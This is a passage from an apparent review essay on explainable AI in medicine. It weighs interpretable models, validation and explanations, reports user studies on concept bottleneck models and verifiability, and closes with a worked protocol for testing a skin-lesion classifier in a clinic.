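Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, recommend testing models with built-in expert knowledge on cases where that knowledge is incomplete or inappropriate. They treat accurate prediction, physiological plausibility, faithfulness, user comprehension and benefit to patients as separate properties. Evidence that a model has one of these properties is a reason to test for the others, but it does not replace those tests.

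### Interpretable models instead of explanations

If experts can read the model itself, they don't have to infer the reasons for its predictions from a separate explanation. Rudin argues that readable models are not usually less accurate when the data consist of meaningful variables. COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting rearrest, uses more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, it was about as accurate as a model with three rules based on age, sex and past offences.

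Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black-box model if an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker policy would require organizations that introduce a black-box model to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. The pneumonia results support trying these alternatives, since the additive model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests, a much less readable method.

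*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that an explanation can be useful without replicating the model. Even an approximation may help clinicians understand how a system behaves, justify their decisions and use the system more accurately. This has to be tested, and results from clinicians so far are mixed.

Rudin's position is strongest for patient records and similar data. With images, a readable final step may still depend on concept scores that carry hidden information. Even a fully readable model needs someone with the right knowledge to examine it. The logistic regression that learned to treat asthma as protective was interpretable, but it would have been dangerous if nobody had corrected it.

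### Validation instead of explanations

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, caution against requiring explanations in health care. They advocate rigorous internal and external validation instead. External validation tests a model on data from places that did not supply its training data. They argue, in part, that clinicians often cannot tell whether an explanation is sensible for an individual patient, so they fall back on intuition.

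The philosopher Alex John London also ranks accuracy above explainability. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on the question and identified London as the leading figure on this side. They found no consensus and no trend over time. A common argument for this side is that doctors already prescribe drugs such as metformin without fully understanding how they work, because the drugs are effective. If doctors prefer a less accurate model because they can understand it, their patients' health may suffer.

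*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) is a position paper with about 50 authors, including Ghassemi. It argues for having communities of experts test and certify AI systems instead of giving users post hoc explanations. It cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased model with explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help the clinicians recognize the bias.

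Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy. Every medical model needs thorough evaluation, but trials are slow and expensive, so developers could use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before a trial begins. The asthma case shows the value of such screening, but screening could also eliminate a model that uses a valid cue clinicians don't yet recognize.

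Cinà and colleagues accept that users are prone to confirmation bias and recommend training. They point out that researchers also misuse *p*-values, and that this is not a good argument for abandoning significance tests. The comparison is somewhat generous to explanations, because a researcher can recalculate a *p*-value from the data, but a clinician usually cannot check an explanation against the model. Their better argument is that a clinician can judge whether "glucose" in a patient record should matter because it has a clear meaning by itself, which a highlighted group of pixels does not.

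Another objection is that the analogy with drugs is flawed, because researchers often expect a drug's measured effect to carry over from a trial to ordinary practice, but a model can fail at another hospital in the same city. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a clinician can compare her patients with the model's training data without an explanation of any output. This seems right, and the retinopathy model's trouble with poor lighting is a reason to test models locally more than to explain their outputs.

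But such testing is rare. According to Marconi and Cabitza (2025), fewer than 4% of machine-learning studies in leading medical informatics journals include external validation. A clinician who would rather rely on a model's record than on its explanations will often find that the model has no record outside the place where it was built.

### Explanations as a reason for trust

Others see explanations as a legitimate way to earn trust. Dramsch, Kuglitsch and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability can foster trust in artificial intelligence in geoscience*, argue that showing how models reach their results can encourage scientists to adopt them. Similarly, *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* asserts that clinicians need to know why a model reached a conclusion before they will trust it, and reports that only 18.8% of the studies it covered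 included any explanation.

Even if these claims are true, they are about what makes people trust a model, and a misleading explanation could also do that. Chanda and colleagues make a stronger argument, that dermatologists can verify familiar reasons, but dermatologists can only check whether a feature is in the lesion, not whether the classifier used it. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that unstable or unfaithful explanations undermine the assurance they are supposed to provide.

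*Unlocking the black box*, an article by Dramsch from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), presents a more modest role for explanations, as one diagnostic tool to use alongside verification, for example to detect spurious correlations in the data. The article also shows why verification needs expert knowledge. If developers optimize a weather model too narrowly for verification scores, it can get excellent scores while its real forecasts get worse. Meteorologists therefore also measure "forecast activity", or how much a model's forecasts vary, because a model can reduce its average error by smoothing out the weather. They use their knowledge of the atmosphere here to design a better test, rather than to judge whether an explanation sounds right.

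### Plausibility as a goal

In 2020, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* called pursuing plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue. Someone who asks for an explanation wants to understand how the model reached its decision, but a developer who aims for plausibility is trying to persuade them that the decision is correct.

Jin and colleagues build on this to argue against using plausibility to select or improve explanation methods. The practice is common. In a review they cite of papers that proposed new methods between 2014 and 2020, 62 of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation measured plausibility, more than used any other criterion. They compare the proper role of an explanation to that of a peer reviewer, whose job is to find faults, so rewarding explanations for being plausible is like rewarding a reviewer for being agreeable.

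They also distinguish trust in one output from trust in the whole system. A plausible explanation can increase trust in a particular diagnosis, but lasting trust in a system depends on being able to predict how it will behave, including when it will fail. If doctors repeatedly accept wrong outputs because the explanations sound right, they may eventually stop trusting the system.

Jin and colleagues do see legitimate uses for plausibility. Researchers can measure whether plausible explanations accompany correct answers more often than wrong ones, and developers can train the model itself to rely on features that experts consider valid. In the Bayesian calculation, successful training raises the prior *P*(*R*). Choosing an explanation method for its plausibility can instead raise the share of invalid reasons that match expert knowledge, say from 30% to 85%, and a match is then almost no evidence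 that the model's reasons are valid. In both cases the expert would see more explanations that match her knowledge, and she could not tell from them whether the developers had improved the model or only its explanations.

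## What helps experts test a model instead of recognising their own reasoning in it?

An expert has to do more than read a familiar explanation to find out whether it reflects valid reasons in the model. With a concept bottleneck model, she can compare each listed concept with the case, or change a concept and see what happens to the output. Recent experiments tested whether people catch more errors this way.

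### Seeing and changing the concepts

Bogani and colleagues ran two experiments with 705 members of the public. In one, 363 people judged whether ten emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people sorted ten photographs into two species of sparrow. Each participant randomly received one of four levels of support: no help, the model's label, the label with six concepts marked as detected or not, or the same display with concepts they could switch on and off. The model was right about eight of each person's ten items, and nobody learned whether their answers were correct.

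| Participants' accuracy | No help | Label only | Label and concepts | Concepts they could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |
| Sparrows the model got right | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |

On the emails that the model got wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. The concepts helped people reject wrong labels, as they are supposed to, but each participant saw only two mislabelled emails, and the difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.047).

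The sparrow experiment did not repeat the result. On birds the model got wrong, accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the four groups. Overall, people who saw concepts did significantly better than people with no help, but not significantly better than people who saw only the label. The benefit came from birds the model got right.

Participants who could change concepts mostly used the feature sensibly. With the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. They classified 88% of birds correctly when they changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none. With the emails, changing a concept made no difference to accuracy.

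In both experiments, about a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, significantly better than with the label alone. The people who made changes may have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the higher accuracy, because excluding the inactive participants did not help in the email experiment. But care may help more in judging whether a bird has a striped chest than whether an email has an "operational tone".

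Bogani and colleagues conclude that bottleneck models help when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people actually change them. The email result fits this poorly, because the only clear improvement in catching errors came in a familiar task with rather subjective concepts, among people who could not change anything. The two experiments differed in several ways, so they cannot show which condition mattered.

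None of these participants were experts. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested a bottleneck model with 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten photographs as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and was right about seven of the ten. All 12 could change the concepts with sliders, and seven did.

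The model was right about 70% of the time. Experts agreed with its diagnosis 82% of the time when they left the concepts alone, and with its original diagnosis 66% of the time when they changed a concept. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that changing concepts helped the experts calibrate their trust, but the experts chose when to make changes and probably did so on photographs where they already doubted the model. An agreement rate close to the model's accuracy also doesn't show calibrated trust unless the experts rejected the wrong diagnoses. Experts who made changes were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who made none.

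The paper also reports that agreement rose to 78% after the changes, but that figure counts a match with any diagnosis the model gave along the way. Since there were only two possible diagnoses, an expert who had made the model switch would count as agreeing whatever she decided. Agreement with the model's last diagnosis was still 66%.

The experts' changes generally made the list of concepts more accurate but did not make the model's diagnoses more accurate. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model weighted the concepts differently from the experts.

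In a second experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with suggestions from one of two models, which had been 99% and 81% accurate in testing. Players who changed concepts agreed with the models more often, but they chose better moves only with the weaker model. With the accurate one, players who could see the concepts but not change them made the best move 91% of the time, compared with 84% for those who changed them. Changes to the accurate model's concepts tended to make its suggestions worse, which could explain the drop, although the differences in accuracy between players who made changes and those who did not were not statistically significant overall. Players who followed these worse suggestions were acting on their own mistakes, presented to them as the model's advice.

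A doctor could also adjust the concepts until the model's output matches her own judgement. She would learn what changes the output, but the output would no longer be a second opinion.

### Noticing that the model relies on the wrong thing

Even a faithful explanation helps only if people object when it reveals a bad reason. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, asked 59 people from a university participant pool to evaluate a simulated AI that judged whether someone near a railway track was in danger. The researchers explained each judgement by showing five other pictures that the AI supposedly represented in a similar way. The AI had used any feature that all five shared with the original picture and ignored any feature that varied.

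The relevant features were the person's distance from the track, the direction they faced and what they were doing, while the background was irrelevant. Participants rated how well the AI had done its job on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Feature | Same in all five pictures | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the track | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

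Participants' ratings did not differ significantly between varied and constant backgrounds. They should have rated the AI higher when backgrounds varied, because an AI that needs a particular background may fail in a new place. Only five participants clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred the same background and 40 had no clear preference. When the AI ignored distance, participants rated it higher if it kept the background the same. They were therefore favouring something close to a shortcut, even though an instruction video had warned them that pictures could be too similar.

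Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have ignored the background because they asked themselves which features make a situation dangerous, an easier question than which features the AI had used. Railway experts might do better, but they might also find it harder to set aside what they know about danger. Similarly, a dermatologist who sees five melanomas, each photographed beside a ruler, may overlook the rulers.

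Experts can also treat explanations mainly as reassurance. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists who mark brief arousals in sleep recordings rated their trust in an AI with explanations at 8.8 and in one without at 7.3. Their average confidence in their own manual scoring was 8.4. One wrote, "Explanations were the confirmation for me".

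### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that most explanations fail to improve decisions because they describe how the model reached its answer, while the user needs to know whether the answer is right. In the paper's maze example, a user told only that the maze has a way out has to trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the path, she can check whether it crosses a wall. She doesn't need to know how the AI found the path, so an unfaithful explanation could serve her just as well for a single decision.

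Fok and Weld collected 29 results from studies of people making decisions with AI advice. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation worked too. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they judged which explanations allowed verification.

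Later experiments broadly fit their argument. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people attempted visual puzzles. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. Seeing its explanation then raised their confidence but left their accuracy about the same (48.8%). With logic questions from a law-school entrance test, written explanations raised accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%, although the AI was right only 60% of the time. A reader can check a written argument against the question step by step, which is harder with a description of a visual pattern. Even so, people who saw these written explanations corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors.

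People's ability to check an answer also depends on what they know. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), summaries of the AI's reasoning worked very well for people who knew how to solve the problem, but for people who did not, they were the most harmful type of explanation tested.

Doctors can rarely check a diagnosis just by looking at an explanation, as they could check a route drawn through a maze. A dermatologist can see grey patterns in a photograph, but she needs a biopsy to verify that the lesion is a melanoma. Fok and Weld think explanations in such fields are more useful for exposing obvious flaws, such as a lung-cancer model relying on something outside the lung. They also warn that a model can be right for the wrong reason, so a doctor who rejects an output because of its explanation may reject a correct diagnosis.

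### What different checks can detect

Because explanations leave so much open, a doctor needs several kinds of check.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Writing down a diagnosis first | Whether the model changed the expert's mind | Errors that she and the model share |
| Faithfulness score | An explanation that misdescribes the model | A wrong answer with a faithful explanation |
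| Retrieving confirmed cases | A case that does not look like the suggested diagnosis | Another diagnosis that looks similar |
| Changing a concept | Whether the output depends on that concept's value | A value that measures something else |
| Testing for a shortcut | Dependence on a suspected cue | Cues that nobody suspects |
| Comparing with local outcomes | How often the model is right about these patients | Why it is right or wrong |

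Writing down a diagnosis first makes it possible to separate reliance from agreement. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, use two rates that depend on such a record:

correct switching = wrong diagnoses she changes to the AI's correct one / all cases where she was wrong and the AI was right

correct resistance = correct diagnoses she keeps / all cases where she was right and the AI was wrong.

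Suppose a dermatologist was initially wrong and the AI right in 40 cases, and she switched to the AI's diagnosis in 28 of them, a rate of 0.70. In another 25 cases she was initially right and the AI wrong, and she kept her diagnosis in 20, a rate of 0.80. Neither rate includes cases where both were wrong from the start, so they do not measure false confirmation.

Recording their own assessment before seeing the AI's does not by itself give experts much protection against wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts did this, and wrong advice still overturned correct assessments at a rate of 7%. In the trial described in *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who gave their own diagnoses first scored 82% and those who saw the AI's first scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. On final diagnoses and next steps alone, the group that saw the AI's first did significantly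 better. A clinic that asks doctors to record their assessments first should therefore do so mainly to learn how the AI affects them.

A faithfulness score is useful only if people use it, and the doctors studied by Han and colleagues gave it less weight than whether the explanation looked right. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) had more success with a different kind of score in *Believing without Seeing*. Their participants had to decide whether an AI had correctly answered a question about a picture they could not see. The score combined the share of visual details in the explanation that a second AI could confirm with how strongly the explanation favoured the chosen answer over the alternatives. In one example, an AI wrongly said that a photograph showed noon. The second AI confirmed half the details, and the explanation scored 0.57 for ruling out other times of day, so the combined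 score was 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.285.

On one set of questions, showing this combined score with the explanation raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and reduced belief in wrong answers by 15.4 points, compared with showing the explanation alone. But the score does not measure faithfulness, because it compares the explanation with the picture rather than with the model's computation. The participants also had little other information, whereas a radiologist can look at the X-ray herself and may ignore a score that contradicts what she sees.

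An expert can directly judge the evidence a system retrieves. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) showed 69 physicians an AI's diagnosis of a chest X-ray and four other X-rays in which doctors had confirmed that diagnosis. Of the physicians, 25 were radiologists. For comparison, the physicians also diagnosed X-rays with only the AI's label, with a saliency map, or with no AI.

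| Physicians' accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed examples | 69% | 27% |
| Saliency map | 65% | 25% |
| Label only | 64% | 27% |
| No AI | 45% | 24% |

Retrieval, which the paper presents as the best method, beat the label alone by five points when the AI was right and had no advantage when the AI was wrong. Each figure has a margin of error of at least 12 points. These results give no sign that the examples helped physicians catch errors. The X-rays that the AI got wrong were difficult even without the AI, which left little room for any method to look harmful.

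One reason may be that all four examples showed the diagnosis the AI had suggested. A physician could see that her patient's X-ray resembled them, but not whether it resembled another disease more. Fok and Weld describe a similar problem in which an AI says which of a maze's three exits is closest. Drawing the path to that exit would not help much in checking the answer, but drawing the shortest path to each exit would. Retrieval might work better if it showed confirmed cases of the suggested diagnosis beside cases of the main alternatives. This would need testing, because in an experiment by Casolin and colleagues with 274 participants, explanations that included examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice, even though they seemed to make the model easier to interpret.

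People also have to want to check the model's claims. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants who were less inclined to rely on the AI used the evidence more, while those more inclined to rely on it used its explanations more. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Optional evidence may therefore be used mostly by people who were already careful.

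Experts can change a concept to test whether it influences the model's output, as researchers did when they strengthened a cyclone feature inside GraphCast. They can also test whether correcting a concept improves the prediction. In the invented model from earlier in this text, the logit is 1.2*c*₁ + 0.8*c*₂ − 1.0, where *c*₁ is grey patterns and *c*₂ an irregular border. Suppose a melanoma has grey patterns and a regular border, but the model gets both concepts wrong, so *c*₁ = 0 and *c*₂ = 1. It gives a 0.45 probability of melanoma. If a dermatologist corrects only the border, the probability falls to 0.27. Her correction is right, but it makes the prediction worse because the border error had partly offset the missed grey patterns.

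Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, measure such effects by how much a correction changes the model's loss, here −ln(probability given to the true diagnosis). They average the increases and decreases separately:

loss after correction = loss before + harm − gain.

Correcting only the border raises the loss by 0.52, while correcting only the grey patterns raises the probability to 0.73 and lowers the loss by 0.48. Correcting one of the two at random would therefore raise the loss by 0.02 on average.

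A developer might therefore try to reduce harm, but a model can also cause little harm by hardly responding to corrections. Lai and colleagues found this problem in models that assess breast ultrasound images. They compared two training methods across seven combinations of training data and three sources of test images. Starting from the same uncorrected predictions, the method designed for the worst cases reduced harm but reduced gain by more in all 21 comparisons. The disadvantage depended heavily on where the images came from. For models trained on images from one hospital, it was 0.009 on that hospital's images but 0.140 and 0.082 on two public collections.

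Correcting a model's concepts can still improve its predictions. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), replacing wrong concepts with the true ones raised the AUC by 0.011 for breast masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. But the researchers already knew which concepts were wrong, which a doctor using the model would not know.

A shortcut test depends less on interpretation. The tester changes only the suspected cue and compares the model's outputs. Given the results of the railway experiment, it would be unwise to rely on users noticing the cue in an explanation.

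Local outcomes matter most to patients, but a doctor also needs to know when the model is likely to be wrong. One option is to hide the model's output when it is unsure. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians judging cases that an AI had got wrong were right 63% of the time alone, 53% with the AI and 62% when the system withheld uncertain outputs. But withholding outputs also made clinicians miss more conditions that were present (false negatives).

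### A protocol for one skin-lesion model

Suppose a clinic is considering a concept bottleneck model that labels skin lesions as melanoma or mole and lists features such as "grey patterns". Before testing the model, the clinic writes down which results would make it reject the model.

To find out how often the model is right about its own patients, the clinic runs it on 400 lesions with known biopsy results, 100 of them melanomas. Doctors do not see the output. If the model finds 82 of the melanomas, the margin of error is

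1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 100) = 0.075,

so its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 74% to 90%. Doctors seldom biopsy lesions that look harmless, so the clinic also has to follow some patients whose lesions it left alone.

To find out whether the model uses rulers, a nurse photographs 60 other lesions twice, once with a ruler and once without. Adding the ruler changes 14 outputs from mole to melanoma and two from melanoma to mole. If rulers made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about four times in a thousand. The clinic asks the developer to fix the problem, then repeats both tests on the new version.

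To check whether the model's "grey patterns" label matches what experts see, two dermatologists label the features in 200 photographs without seeing the model's list. The clinic compares the model's labels with theirs, especially for grey lesions without rulers and lesions with rulers but no grey. It then enters the dermatologists' values into the model, first one at a time and then together, and calculates the harm and gain to the diagnosis. If single corrections often make the diagnosis worse, doctors should not treat a corrected output as a second opinion.

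A clinic can run a small trial to test whether a model's reasons help doctors catch its errors. Dermatologists write down a diagnosis for each lesion, then see either the model's label or the label with reasons, chosen at random. The clinic includes enough known errors to measure how often doctors resist wrong advice. Suppose that when the model is wrong, doctors keep 42 of 60 correct diagnoses (70%) if they see only the label and 33 of 60 (55%) if they also see reasons. The margin of error on this 15-point difference is about 17 points, and wider if the same doctors contributed many of the answers. The clinic cannot conclude that the reasons do harm, but it has no evidence that they help. It could show only the label until a larger trial shows whether the reasons help.

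If the clinic adopts the model, each dermatologist records her own diagnosis before she sees the output, then explicitly accepts or rejects the output. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) recommends documenting such confirmation before AI advice enters a patient's record. Disagreements between the dermatologist and the model will attract attention anyway. To find errors they share, the clinic also sends one in 20 of the lesions both called harmless to another dermatologist, who sees neither opinion. Every three months, it compares the recorded diagnoses with biopsy results and follow-up visits. When the clinic buys a new camera or the developer updates the model, the clinic repeats the ruler test and the comparison with known outcomes before doctors see any more outputs.
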